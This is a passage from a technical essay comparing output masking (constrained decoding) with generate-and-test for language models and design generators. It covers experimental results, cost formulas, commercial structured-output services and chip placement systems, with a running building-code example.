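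A mask that forbids some valid programs or allows some invalid ones is harmless if the model never writes those programs. For example, Biagiola and colleagues imagine a mask for Java 25 applied to a model that has seen only Java 8 programs. The mask allows newer features that a Java 8 compiler would reject, but the model won't use them because it has never seen them.

They define the alignment of the three languages as the share of all their programs that belong to every one of them:

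alignment = |M ∩ C ∩ T| / |M ∪ C ∪ T|.

An ignorant generator scores below 1 even with a perfect mask (C = T), because its M contains invalid programs. A perfect mask can also lead to awkward output, because the sets record which programs are possible but not how likely each one is. For example, the mask that produced nine awkward restaurants out of ten was perfect in this sense. Biagiola and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in counting a perfect mask as an ideal case.

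The main experiment used TypeScript. An existing mask enforces most of the language's rules but does not support functions used before their definition, programmer-defined types, or imported code. Six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters wrote solutions to 159 programming problems, ten times at each of three levels of randomness. Two of the models also wrote solutions to a second set of 390 problems.

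The mask reduced the share of programs that passed their tests in every setting except two, where the difference was not significant. At the lowest randomness, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the first set without the mask and 72.3% with it. With the mask, some weaker models wrote more programs that compiled, but not more that were correct.

One problem was to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without a mask, Gemma-2-2B called a function named "isPalindrome" and defined it further down, which is legal in TypeScript. The mask blocked this call after the model had written "is", because the function was not yet defined. The model completed the name as "isNaN", an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then wrote a helper function but never called it. The program compiled but gave wrong results. In other cases, a forced choice like this sent the model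 into a loop that ended only at the time or length limit.

Such conflicts were common. Without a mask, Gemma-2-2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the mask's checker would have rejected 982 (23%) of them. At the lowest randomness setting, the models assigned significantly lower probability to the masked programs on about 22% of problems, averaged over the models and tests. On the problems that Gemma-2-2B solved both with and without the mask, the probabilities hardly differed. The loss therefore seems to be concentrated in the problems where the mask pushed the model away from its usual solution.

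Some of the ten-point loss comes from the software. For Qwen2.5-32B on the first set, 3.5% of the masked programs ran out of time or tokens, and the checker sometimes crashed. A faster and more reliable mask would recover part of the loss.

Biagiola and colleagues then trained two models to write programs that pass the mask's checker. They picked the problems on which fewer than one in ten of a model's programs passed, and rewarded the model whenever one did. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy under the mask rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the mask. For Gemma-2-2B, the gap between masked and unmasked accuracy on the first set closed mainly because the unmasked programs got worse. These results may overstate the benefit of training, since the final test included the training problems.

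The training also taught the models about the rules. With the mask switched off, the share of programs on the first set that satisfied the mask's checker rose from 72% to 92%. Such training would therefore be unsuitable when the generator is meant to stay ignorant of the rules. Loosening the mask until it matches the rule instead leaves the generator unchanged. Biagiola and colleagues recommend starting with a sound mask, since its guarantee already holds, and then making it less strict.

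### Small restrictions with large effects

Biagiola and colleagues varied the strictness of a mask directly, using TOML, a simple format for settings files. They wrote one mask that allowed the complete grammar and four stricter masks that each disallowed one optional feature. A model could still express the required data under every mask. The table gives the share of 100 tasks in which the file exactly matched the reference solution, averaged over ten runs.

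| Mask | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No dotted names | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before an equals sign | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete mask helped the weakest model most, because that model made the most syntax errors without it. The mask could still let through files that defined the same name twice, because a grammar can't forbid this. Qwen2.5-32B made 102 errors in 1,000 unmasked files, 66 of them conflicts between names. With the mask, 6.6% of its files were still invalid, which suggests that the mask removed nearly all the other errors.

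With the stricter masks, the size of a restriction was a poor guide to how much it lowered scores. A ban on comments had no effect, but a ban on the space before an equals sign, which changes one symbol in the grammar, reduced the largest model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%. About 97% of that model's runs under the ban hit the limit on time or length. For two of the three models, this ban lowered the score more than the wider ban on all optional spaces did. The drop seems to depend on how often a restriction blocks what the model would usually write, and these models almost always write the space before an equals sign.

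### Familiar formats and unfamiliar rules

The TypeScript and TOML experiments come closest to testing a generator that does not know the rule. The models could write both languages well but had not been trained on the extra restrictions in the masks, so they kept starting programs that the mask would not let them finish. A design generator that did not know the fire code would likewise keep starting buildings that its mask would not let it finish.

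The comparison is too harsh on masking in one way. The extra restrictions had no value of their own, so every program that the mask spoiled was a pure loss. A fire code does have value, and a design that breaks it is useless to the client. For a building, a fair test would compare the masked design with the best legal design that the generator could have produced some other way.

Most of the other tests probably underestimate how much masking lowers answer quality. They use formats such as JSON and Markdown, which are common in training data, and the prompt usually describes the format as well. The model then mostly follows the rule without the mask, which corrects only occasional errors. The average loss of 1.6 points that Lee and colleagues attribute to masking comes from tests of this type, and they warn against applying their results to constraints that determine whether an output is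 correct.

They also left out the condition in which a mask enforces a format that the prompt never mentions, because the models' output became incoherent. That condition is the most relevant to a generator that does not know the rules. A building generator might be less affected, since it can often satisfy a rule by changing a single door, whereas a model that would otherwise write prose has to change its whole output to produce JSON. But a rule that conflicts with the generator's usual choices at nearly every step could be as disruptive as the ban on spaces.

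## Comparisons of blocking with rejecting: the cost of finding a valid output

Generate-and-test uses computing time to produce designs that it then discards, while masking uses it to check the rule at every step, including the many steps where the generator's choice would have been legal anyway. Which method takes less time depends mainly on how often the generator produces a legal design on its own and how long each check takes.

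### The cost of rejecting

Let Z again be the unmasked validity rate, the share of the generator's designs that are legal. If attempts are independent, the first legal design appears on attempt *k* with probability (1 − Z)^(*k* − 1) × Z. The average number of attempts is therefore

Z + 2(1 − Z)Z + 3(1 − Z)²Z + … = 1/Z.

Suppose a design takes 500 steps and the generator has an independent 1% chance of breaking the rule at each step. Then Z, the probability that an attempt produces a legal design, is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, and rejection needs about 152 attempts on average to find one. There is a 37% chance that the first 152 attempts all fail, and a 95% chance of success requires 455 attempts.

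The number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the design, reaching about 23,000 at 1,000 steps. It falls quickly as the generator improves. With an error rate of 0.1%, a 500-step design needs fewer than two attempts.

Much of this computation goes into finishing designs that are already illegal. A program that detects an error immediately can abandon the design there, or go back one step and sample again. The table compares the methods for the 500-step design.

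| Method | Generator steps per legal design | Rule checks per legal design |
|---|---|---|
| Finish each design, then check it | 76,100 | 152, each on a whole design |
| Abandon each design at its first error | 15,100 | 15,100 |
| Redraw only the step that failed | 500 | 505 |
| Check all 1,000 options at every step | 500 | 500,000 |

Redrawing a step needs no further work from the generator because it has already computed the probabilities for that step. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) proves that redrawing gives exactly the masked distribution, so it is a way to apply a mask with less computation. Redrawing therefore distorts the distribution in the same way as masking, whereas abandoning whole designs preserves the conditional distribution.

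Their method also removes each rejected option, so that it never checks the same one twice. If *s* is the total probability of the allowed options, the average number of checks at a step is

1 + Σ p(x) / (p(x) + *s*),

where the sum runs over the forbidden options x. At the restaurant door, *s* was 0.40 and the forbidden doors had probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10. The average is 1 + 0.50/0.90 + 0.10/0.50, or 1.76 checks, compared with four for a mask that examines every door. For a language model with 100,000 tokens, the saving can be enormous.

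### The break-even point

Let *n* be the number of steps, *g* the time the generator needs for one step, *c* the time spent on checking the rule at one step, and *C* the time needed to test a finished design. The average time per legal design is then

- rejecting: (*n* × *g* + *C*) / Z
- blocking: *n* × (*g* + *c*)

If testing a finished design takes almost no time, blocking is cheaper when

(*g* + *c*) / *g* < 1/Z.

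The left side is the factor by which the mask slows the generator down, and the right side is the average number of attempts. In the 500-step example, a mask is worth using unless it makes the generator more than 152 times slower. Length cancels out of the left side but still affects the comparison, because Z normally falls as designs get longer.

The formula for blocking leaves out the time spent preparing the mask and the work lost to dead ends. Operators can spread the preparation time over all the designs that use the mask. If only half of the masked designs finish legally and the system starts again after each failure, the work doubles. Going back one step at a time can be worse. With two options at each step, the system may try about a million failed endings before it undoes a choice that proves fatal 20 steps later.

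### What masks have cost in practice

Early masks for language models were often very slow. Netz, Reimer and Rumpe (2024), in *Using Grammar Masking to Ensure Syntactic Validity in LLM-based Modeling Tasks*, asked small models to describe software systems as class diagrams in a textual notation. With a grammar mask, the share of Llama 3's diagrams that a parser accepted rose from 46.5% to 92.6%, but the average time per diagram rose from 5.7 to 74.1 seconds. If retries were independent, getting a valid diagram would have taken an average of about 12 seconds by rejecting and about 80 by masking.

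More recent systems have reduced this overhead by checking only the options the generator is about to use. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a checker that tests whether an unfinished TypeScript program can still become well-typed. With Gemma 2 2B, the first token drawn passed the check at 99.4% of steps. Averaged over six models, generation took 39% longer on one set of problems and 52% longer on another. When the checker had to examine every token in the vocabulary, no program was finished within the five-minute limit.

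*TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) applies a similar approach to Rust, a programming language with strict rules on types and memory. Its checker takes about a second, so the system runs it only on the most promising partial program. If the check fails, the system goes back to the last valid line. Before checking an unfinished function, it closes any open brackets and adds a placeholder for the missing result. The share of programs that compiled rose from 63.8% to 88.3%, while the average time rose from 4.7 to 21.4 seconds.

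The table below applies the break-even formula to these results and to two of Lipkin and colleagues' tasks. In the simple case, blocking takes less time than rejecting if the slowdown is smaller than the expected number of attempts.

*Expected attempts and slowdowns (author's own calculation from the published figures)*

| Task and model | Valid without blocking | Expected attempts (1/Z) | Slowdown from blocking |
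|---|---|---|---|
| Class diagrams, Llama 3 8B (Netz and colleagues) | 46.5% | 2.1 | 13 |
| Class diagrams, Phi-3 Mini (Netz and colleagues) | 36.6% | 2.7 | 34 |
| Rust programs, CodeLlama-7B (Princis and colleagues) | 63.8% | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| TypeScript programs, Gemma 2 2B (Mündler and colleagues) | 83.8% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| JSON documents, Llama 3.1 8B (Lipkin and colleagues) | 68.3% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Text patterns, checking every token (Lipkin and colleagues) | 57.0% | 1.8 | 69 |
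| Text patterns, redrawing failed tokens (Lipkin and colleagues) | 57.0% | 1.8 | 1.3 |

By this measure, rejecting is better than blocking in every row except the last. Maninger and colleagues' study of web requests gives a similar result. Their mask made one model three to four times slower, cutting its speed from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10. When the prompt already supplied the address and the models only had to fill in the arguments, about 59% of the unmasked outputs ran and contained no illegal argument, so getting a legal request would take about 1.7 attempts on average.

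These slowdowns are partly due to unoptimised software. Maninger and colleagues describe their program as a prototype, and Netz and colleagues point to a system that prepares grammar masks in advance and adds only about 10% to the running time. With that overhead, blocking would be faster than rejecting whenever fewer than 91% of outputs were valid.

The models in the table had also learned many of the rules from the large amount of code in their training data, and for the class diagrams the prompt included examples. Gemma 7B seems to have learned much less of the diagram notation. Netz and colleagues report that 0.003% of its diagrams were valid without a mask, which is impossible for about 1,000 diagrams. If the true figure was 0.3%, a valid diagram would take about 330 attempts, and even a mask that slowed generation 34-fold would take far less time.

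A building generator that did not know the fire code would probably be closer to this case. If a building had to satisfy 100 independent requirements and the generator met each one 90% of the time, it would take about 38,000 attempts on average to produce a legal building.

### Why retries do worse than the average suggests

The expected number of attempts in the table assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that half of a client's briefs are easy, with every design legal, and half are hard, with only 1% legal. The easy briefs take one attempt each and the hard ones take 100 on average, so the average across all briefs is 50.5 attempts. Using the overall share of legal designs, which is also 50.5%, would give an estimate of only about two.

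Lipkin and colleagues' text patterns show how large this effect can be. Llama 3.1 8B matched the required pattern 57% of the time, but ten attempts produced no match for 22% of the patterns. If every pattern had been equally hard, ten attempts would all have failed only about once in 4,600 cases. Redrawing failed tokens produced a match 99% of the time with a single output.

Retries may also fail because, without some randomness, a second attempt at the same task gives the same output as the first. Netz and colleagues' system always picked the most likely token that the mask allowed, and Maninger and colleagues' models also took the most likely option. Adding randomness allows retries to produce different outputs but may lower the validity rate.

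Lipkin and colleagues compared blocking and rejecting directly. In the table, blocking means redrawing failed tokens in one output, and rejecting means producing ten outputs and discarding the invalid ones. The percentages are shares of valid outputs for JSON and text patterns, and shares of correct answers for database queries and planning goals.

| Task | One output, no rule | One output, blocking | Ten outputs, rejecting |
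|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% in 0.79 s | 56.9% in 1.07 s | 60.0% in 2.76 s |
| JSON documents | 68.3% in 2.37 s | 78.1% in 3.78 s | 84.5% in 6.24 s |
| Planning goals | 3.2% in 1.07 s | 18.0% in 0.77 s | 20.5% in 4.55 s |
| Text patterns | 57.0% in 0.10 s | 99.3% in 0.13 s | 78.1% in 0.28 s |

Blocking did best on the text patterns, where the check accepts an unfinished text only if it can still be completed to match the pattern. On JSON documents, the check detected only some violations before the document was complete, so 22% of the documents generated with blocking were still invalid, and rejecting did better. Blocking therefore loses much of its advantage when the mask is inexact.

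Of the four tasks, planning goals is the closest to a case where the generator rarely succeeds by itself. Blocking achieved almost the same accuracy as ten attempts in about a sixth of the time. The check for this task included a small simulation of the plan, which shows that a mask can use a simulation if it is fast enough. When Lipkin and colleagues combined blocking with a method that compares several partial outputs and corrects the distribution, accuracy rose to 52.8%.

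The times favour rejecting in one respect, because the ten outputs ran in parallel on a graphics processor and so took much less than ten times as long as one. A client with enough hardware could run all 152 attempts at once to get a design quickly, but would still pay for the electricity. The steps of a single masked design have to run one after another.

Princis and colleagues' comparison has the opposite bias. With up to five attempts, one after another, CodeLlama-7B solved 57.6% of a set of Python problems in 5.7 seconds each. When it wrote five programs in parallel, with checks during generation, it solved 60.7% in 3.2 seconds each. The parallel version used almost twice as many generator steps, so at least part of its speed came from the hardware.

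Most of the improvement in accuracy came from unit tests rather than blocking. Unit tests run a finished program on examples with known answers. With five programs in parallel, the model solved 32.3% of the problems without any checks, 34.0% with a syntax check during generation, and 60.0% with unit tests.

### Blocking only after a failure

Mündler and colleagues combined the two methods by having each model write its program without a mask first, then write a new one with the mask on only if the first didn't compile. On one set of problems, this reduced the number of programs that failed to compile from 103 to 44 out of 636 for Gemma 2 2B, and from 17 to 2 for Qwen2.5-32B.

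This order may explain why Mündler and colleagues' results look better than those of Biagiola and colleagues, who masked every TypeScript program and found that fewer passed their tests. Mündler and colleagues' mask could not break a program that already compiled, and the share of correct programs rose by an average of 3.5% in relative terms. The mask's running time also matters less, because only about one in six of Gemma's programs needed masking.

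The arrangement works only if the generator often succeeds without the mask. At 152 attempts per legal design, the unmasked attempt would nearly always fail and only add work. The arrangement also requires a reliable test of the finished design, since a design that wrongly passes never reaches the mask.

### Rules that are too expensive to check at every step

Some rules can be checked once per design but would take too long to check at every step. In an invented example, generating a building takes 10 seconds and simulating a fire in it takes an hour. The building must also obey rules on doors and distances, which are quick to check and which 0.66% of unmasked designs obey. One in five of the designs that obey these rules passes the simulation.

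| Method | Designs generated | Simulations | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate every design | 761 | 761 | 763 hours |
| Check the cheap rules first, then simulate | 761 | 5 | 7.1 hours |
| Mask the cheap rules, then simulate | 5 | 5 | 5.0 hours |
| Simulate at every step | 1 | at least 500 | at least 500 hours |

Running the quick checks before the simulation saves the most time and doesn't require a mask. Masking to enforce the quickly checked rules then saves another two hours, because the generator no longer produces hundreds of designs that break them. Simulating at every step would take far too long even if the system examined only one option each time, and a fire simulation may mean little for a building that has no roof yet.

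The comparison assumes that masked designs pass the simulation as often as unmasked designs that obey the quick-to-check rules. That may be too optimistic, because masking can make awkward layouts more common, such as the restaurant with its second exit squeezed in behind the kitchen. If only one masked design in ten passed, masking would require ten hours of simulation and be slower than rejecting. In this example, masking is slower whenever the pass rate is below about 14%. The longer the final test takes, the more the quality of the masked candidates matters, and the stronger the case for a method that corrects the distribution.

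*Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints*, by Ma, Lai and colleagues, similarly divides rules between generation and testing. The system produces structured engineering models, including descriptions of car software and railways. During generation, a mask enforces rules that the system can apply to an unfinished model, such as which elements and values may appear. Other programs then check the rules that depend on the complete model, and a final check compares the result with the client's request.

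The final check matters because a system can sometimes satisfy a rule by removing whatever the rule applies to. Ma and colleagues give the example of a car in which an event must start a piece of software every 10 milliseconds. If the event refers to software that doesn't exist, deleting the event removes the error, but the car then lacks a function that the client asked for.

When a model fails a check, the system uses a language model to repair it. In the railway experiment, 23 of 72 runs met all the requirements before repair and 51 did afterward. Repair can save a lot of work if a design has only one fault, and it would be especially attractive after an hour-long simulation.

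None of these experiments generated floor plans, and the balance between blocking and rejecting could shift either way for them. A single wall can affect many rooms, which makes checks take more computation, but a designer can often fix a door without redrawing the building.

An error report also reveals part of the rule to the generator. Retrying without one avoids this and may not reduce accuracy much. In Princis and colleagues' tests, CodeLlama-7B solved 57.6% of the problems when it just tried again, but 47.5% when the prompt included its failed attempts, partly because it tended to make small edits instead of writing a new program.

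## What deployed masking systems enforce: structured-output services and chip placement

Masks are already in commercial use. Companies that sell access to language models use them to make answers fit a format that a customer's software can read, and chip designers use them to keep components from crowding or overlapping. In both cases, engineers chose which rules to enforce with masks and which to leave for later, and the masks omit several kinds of rule that are common in building codes.

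### Which constraints the providers enforce

Customers describe the format they want in JSON Schema, a standard language for specifying the fields of a JSON document and the values each may take. A schema for a restaurant's main exit might require a field for the door type, list the permitted types and set a minimum width of 800 mm. The provider applies the schema as a mask while the model writes.

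OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each support only part of the language. The table below draws on OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer guides, both titled *Structured outputs*, and on Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. Entries in italics rest only on dottxt's *Provider Comparison*, which dottxt last verified in February 2026. These entries are less certain because dottxt sells a competing service and its table shows Gemini lacking two features that Google says it has added.

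| Constraint | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Yes, and no field may be optional | Yes, with at most 24 optional fields | *Yes* |
| List of permitted values | Yes, up to 1,000 values per schema | Yes, but capital letters may differ | *Yes* |
| Text pattern | Yes | Simple patterns only | *No* |
| Minimum or maximum number | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimum or maximum length of a list | Yes | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | *Yes* |
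| Alternatives (either A or B) | Yes, except at the top level | Yes, for at most 16 fields | Yes |
| Conditions (if A, then B) | No | *No* | *No* |
| Response to an unsupported constraint | Error | Error, unless a software tool rewrites the schema first | *Ignores it* |

All three providers can therefore enforce the simplest kind of regulation, a list of approved products. A minimum door width is also simple, but Anthropic's service can't enforce it as a numeric limit. Amazon's similar service doesn't support numeric limits either, according to the AWS guide *Structured output*.

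A developer can sometimes get around this by listing the permitted numbers. Door widths from 800 to 2,000 mm in steps of 50 mm give only 25 values. The mask then excludes a door of 925 mm, which the regulation allows, but that may not matter if manufacturers don't make one. Listing is less practical for a corridor, which can have any length.

OpenAI enforces numeric limits, text patterns and limits on the length of a list, but not for models that a customer has trained further on its own data. An architecture firm that trained an OpenAI model on its floor plans would lose the numeric part of the mask.

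### Rules that connect two fields

The Hong Kong rule on exit doors is a condition: if the floor is for more than 30 people, the door must not open inwards only. Although none of the three providers appears to support conditions directly, a developer can rewrite this one as two alternatives:

- the capacity is at most 30, and the door may be of any type;
- the capacity is at least 31, and the door is one of the legal types.

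If the generator writes a capacity of 80, only the second alternative is still possible, so the mask removes the inward-opening door. This works with OpenAI's service if the alternatives are inside a field rather than at the top level of the schema. With Anthropic's service, the developer would also have to replace the two limits on capacity with lists of numbers.

The rewriting becomes unwieldy when many facts interact. If the legal choices depend on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the building has sprinklers, there can be 1,024 cases. A schema that lists each case separately, with a field for each fact, would need 10,240 fields, and OpenAI allows 5,000. A more compact schema could share fields between cases, but OpenAI also limits nesting to ten levels.

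Arithmetic between fields is harder still, because standard JSON Schema cannot express a rule that one number must be at least 8% of another. A developer could enforce the daylight rule by dividing rooms into bands by floor area. Every room from 20 to 25 m² would need at least 2 m² of glazing, which is exactly 8% for the largest room in the band and 10% for the smallest. Narrower bands would exclude fewer legal rooms but need more cases.

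Alternatively, the developer could generate the design in stages. The model first generates a floor area, say 24 m². A program multiplies this by 0.08 and sends a new schema that sets the minimum window area to 1.92 m². OpenAI lets developers change the schema between responses in a conversation with its GPT-6 models. The same method could enforce the 300 m² limit on the restaurant's total floor area. If the dining room is 180 m², the next schema would limit the kitchen to 70 m², leaving the 50 m² needed for the toilets and the store.

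In this arrangement, the developer's program contains most of the rule, and the provider's mask enforces only the number the program has calculated. Zhang and colleagues similarly rebuilt their grammar whenever the program declared a new name.

Field order matters here too. OpenAI generates fields in schema order. Anthropic puts all required fields before the optional ones, so if the capacity is optional and the door is required, the model will generate the door before the capacity. Making both fields required avoids this.

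### What happens to a rule that the mask cannot enforce

An error message is the safest response to an unsupported constraint, because the developer learns that the mask is incomplete. OpenAI returns an error when the developer has asked for strict enforcement. According to dottxt, Gemini ignores constraints it does not support. A developer could then send a schema with an unsupported rule, receive a well-formed design and wrongly assume that the design follows the rule. Checking the output against the full schema would reveal any violation.

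Anthropic's service also returns an error, but the company supplies a tool that avoids it. According to Anthropic, the tool moves unsupported constraints from the schema into the field descriptions, so a minimum width of 800 mm becomes a sentence that the model reads. dottxt adds that the software then checks the response against the original constraints. These constraints are therefore enforced by prompting and generate-and-test instead of masking.

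This is a sensible fallback for most customers. But it would defeat the purpose of withholding the rules from a generator, and a developer might not notice because the tool rewrites the schema automatically.

Even without this tool, these services give the model information about the format. Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt, or background instructions, that explains the expected format. When OpenAI launched its service in 2024, it both constrained its models and trained them to understand complicated schemas, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*. In the company's own test, the new model with this feature matched the schema every time, while an older model, GPT-4-0613, matched it less than 40% of the time. That comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the mask, because the model had also changed.

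OpenAI's simpler JSON mode, which guarantees well-formed JSON but doesn't enforce a particular schema, can fail when the model doesn't know the format. OpenAI tells developers that they must instruct the model to write JSON, because otherwise it may produce spaces until it reaches the length limit. The service returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the conversation.

The likely explanation is that JSON allows any number of spaces between its elements. When a model favors ordinary prose, the mask blocks most of its preferred tokens but allows one space after another, because the output could still be completed as valid JSON. The model keeps adding spaces and never completes it. A building generator could get stuck in the same way if its mask allowed steps that changed nothing, such as moving a chair back and forth. Limiting the number of such steps would prevent the loop, but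 it wouldn't make the generator better at finding a legal design.

### Delays, limits and exceptions

Anthropic's service compiles a schema into a grammar before applying it, which delays the first request. The service keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so later requests with the same schema are much faster. A customer who checks thousands of invoices against one schema will hardly notice the delay. But the staged method for the daylight rule needs a new schema whenever the numbers change. If compiling took two seconds and a building needed 500 different schemas, the delays would add up to almost 17 minutes.

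Some schemas are too complicated to compile. Anthropic stops compiling after 180 seconds and limits the size of the grammar. It warns that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, and that fields with several possible types are especially hard to compile. Features interact, so a schema can stay within every published limit and still be too complex. Anthropic's suggestions include making more fields required, flattening nested structures and splitting the work into several requests. Splitting a building code across requests would bring back the problem of separate masks that together lead to a dead end.

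*JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested four open-source masking systems (Guidance, Outlines, llama.cpp and XGrammar) and the structured-output services of OpenAI and Google on about 10,000 real-world schemas and the official JSON Schema test suite. It measured how efficiently each system generated outputs, how many types of constraint it covered and how good the outputs were. It concluded that the schemas were a significant challenge for both the models and the masking systems. The masking systems have probably improved since, but the providers' current lists of unsupported features suggest that coverage is still a problem.

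The guarantee also has exceptions, even for supported constraints. If the model refuses a request on safety grounds, its refusal doesn't have to match the schema. An answer that reaches the length limit may stop halfway through a field. Anthropic warns that a value from a list may come back with different capitalisation, without any error. Software that reads the output therefore has to ignore case, and a developer shouldn't use two product codes that differ only in case.

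More seriously, as *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) points out, these masks don't check whether the values a model extracts from a document are correct. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values to fill in the fields when the input has nothing to do with the schema. Similarly, if a schema requires two exits and the site has room for only one, the model may describe a second exit that nobody could build. OpenAI advises telling the model what to return in such cases. For a building, the schema should also include an option to report that no legal design was found.

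### How Google's chip placer uses a mask

Chip placement resembles building design more than form-filling does, because the generator has to arrange objects of different sizes in a limited space. A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memory, and up to billions of small logic gates called standard cells. The designer wants short wires, since long ones slow the chip down and use more power. But the components must not overlap or be packed so tightly that there is no room for wires.

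*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at Google in which a neural network places the macros one at a time. The system divides the chip into a grid, averaging about 30 rows by 30 columns in the experiments, so the network chooses among roughly 900 grid cells at each step. The mask removes any grid cell where adding the macro would push the density, the share of space that components fill, over a limit. It also removes grid cells the chip's design reserves for something else. After the last macro is placed, a separate program places the standard cells by treating the wires as springs that pull connected components together.

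The network learns by trial and error. It receives no reward until the chip is complete, when it gets a score based on estimated wire length and congestion, the crowding of wires in one area. Congestion lowers the score, but the mask doesn't block congested placements. Mirhoseini and colleagues call congestion a soft constraint and density a hard one.

The system is arranged this way largely for speed. Training the network takes hundreds of thousands of practice placements, and commercial design software takes many hours, sometimes more than a day, to evaluate each one. At ten hours each, 100,000 evaluations would take one machine 114 years, so the system uses estimates that take milliseconds.

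The mask checks only the macro that the network is about to place, so it can allow a placement that leaves no room for a later macro. On a strip ten units long, blocks of 4, 3 and 3 units fit exactly. But if the 4-unit block goes first and starts two units from the left, it leaves gaps of 2 and 4 units, and only one of the 3-unit blocks fits. Google's system places the largest macros first, which Mirhoseini and colleagues say makes this problem less likely, though they don't claim that it rules the problem out.

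Before each choice, the network also receives the mask as an input, along with a description of the circuit. The mask shows which cells are available for the current macro, so the network can learn to plan around the limit, which may improve its placements. But because the network is given the rule's effects at every step, the system is a poor test of whether masking keeps a generator from learning the rule.

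### A mask that prevents overlap

*MaskPlace* (Lai, Mu and Luo, 2022) uses a mask to enforce the exact rule that no two blocks may overlap. Its grid has 224 rows and 224 columns, or 50,176 positions. For each new block, the program starts with every position within the chip and removes those where the block would overlap one already placed.

This calculation is simple because the blocks are rectangles. Suppose a block 4 cells wide and 4 cells high has its lower left corner at column 10, row 10, and the next block is 3 cells wide and 2 cells high. The new block overlaps the old one if its lower left corner is in columns 8 to 13 and rows 9 to 13. The mask therefore removes 6 × 5 = 30 positions. The program repeats this for each block on the chip, which takes less work than testing all 50,176 positions separately.

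If the system places every block, no blocks overlap. But like Google's mask, this one doesn't check whether the remaining blocks will still fit, so it is unsound in the terms of the earlier proofs. Lai and colleagues choose the order of the blocks partly by size, as Google does.

As in Google's system, the network receives the mask before it chooses a position. It also receives a "wire mask", which gives the increase in wire length for every position. This map gives the network information about quality but, despite its name, doesn't forbid any position. The reward after each step also depends on the increase in wire length.

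### Penalising overlap instead

Older placement programs usually treat overlap as a cost. DREAMPlace, for example, moves the blocks around to minimise

wire length + λ × density penalty,

where λ sets the importance of avoiding crowding. The result can still contain overlaps, because a shorter wire may be worth the penalty. If moving two blocks closer together saves 10 units of wire and adds 1 unit to the penalty, the program will move them whenever λ is below 10.

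Lai and colleagues compare four systems on one test circuit. The wire lengths in the table are estimates based on the smallest rectangle around each group of connected points.

| System | Treatment of overlap | Overlapping area | Estimated wire length (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMPlace | Penalty | 8.06% | 10.4 |
| Google's system | Mask on density | 0.80% | 34.5 |
| DeepPR | Treats all blocks as the same size | 85.23% | 43.9 |
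| MaskPlace | Mask on overlap | 0% (claimed) | 8.3 |

The caption reporting these results gives MaskPlace an overlap of 0.80%, the same as Google's system. This is probably a misprint, since MaskPlace can satisfy a limit of 0% according to the same caption, and the method rules out overlaps by construction.

The rules a mask can enforce depend on how the system describes the objects. DeepPR, another system that learns by trial and error, places blocks on a 32-by-32 grid as if they all had the same unit size, so two large blocks can be in different cells and still cover much of the same area. The equivalent in a building would be a rule that no two rooms may have the same centre.

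Google's mask has a milder version of this problem, because a limit on density still allows some overlaps. Some of the 0.80% may also come from the components that the spring method placed, which the mask didn't control.

On this circuit, MaskPlace's wires were about 20% shorter than DREAMPlace's, even though DREAMPlace could save wire by letting blocks overlap. A strict mask is therefore compatible with a good placement. The comparison doesn't show that the mask caused the improvement, because the systems also differ in their grids, their rewards and the circuit information their networks receive. It also covers only one circuit, which Lai and colleagues chose to illustrate their own method.

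A program such as DREAMPlace needs a further step, called legalisation, to move overlapping blocks apart. Lai and colleagues note that this step can lengthen the wires considerably, and that it can fail if the chip has too little free space. But DREAMPlace can move every block as it improves the design. A masked generator that places blocks one at a time can't go back and move earlier ones, so an early mistake may force later blocks into poor positions.

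A coarse grid can also lower quality. Google's system puts the centre of each macro at the centre of a grid cell, so it never uses the positions in between, although many would be legal. A finer grid makes more of these positions available but gives the network more options to choose from.

### Rules left for later checks

The two placement systems deal with other requirements in different ways and at different times.

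| Requirement | Google's system | MaskPlace |
|---|---|---|
| Space for the blocks | Mask on density | Mask on overlap |
| Short wires | Reward at the end | Reward after each step |
| Congestion | Reward at the end | Limit applied after training |
| Power and timing | Evaluated later by commercial software | Influenced only through wire length |

MaskPlace's treatment of congestion comes closest to using a mask to enforce a rule the generator has not learned. The network is trained without the congestion limit. When it places a new chip, a separate component applies the limit to the network's probabilities before the final choice. The network has, however, learned to keep wires short, which usually reduces congestion as well.

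Neither mask enforces the design rules that a chip must satisfy before a factory can make it. Software checks these rules after another program has routed the wires. An earlier research group tried to predict the number of violations from the positions of the macros alone, and used the prediction to choose better positions. Mirhoseini and colleagues object that later steps can change the placement and wiring dramatically, which makes the prediction invalid. They add that the group tested circuits with no more than six macros, far fewer than a modern chip has.

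The same objection would apply to a building whose pipes and cables are laid out after its walls. A rule on the distance between a gas pipe and an electrical cable concerns objects that don't exist yet when the generator draws the rooms. The mask for the rooms could reserve a generous space for both, which would use up some floor area, or the designers could leave the rule to a second mask that controls the routing.

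## Molecule generators: guaranteed validity compared with filtering afterwards

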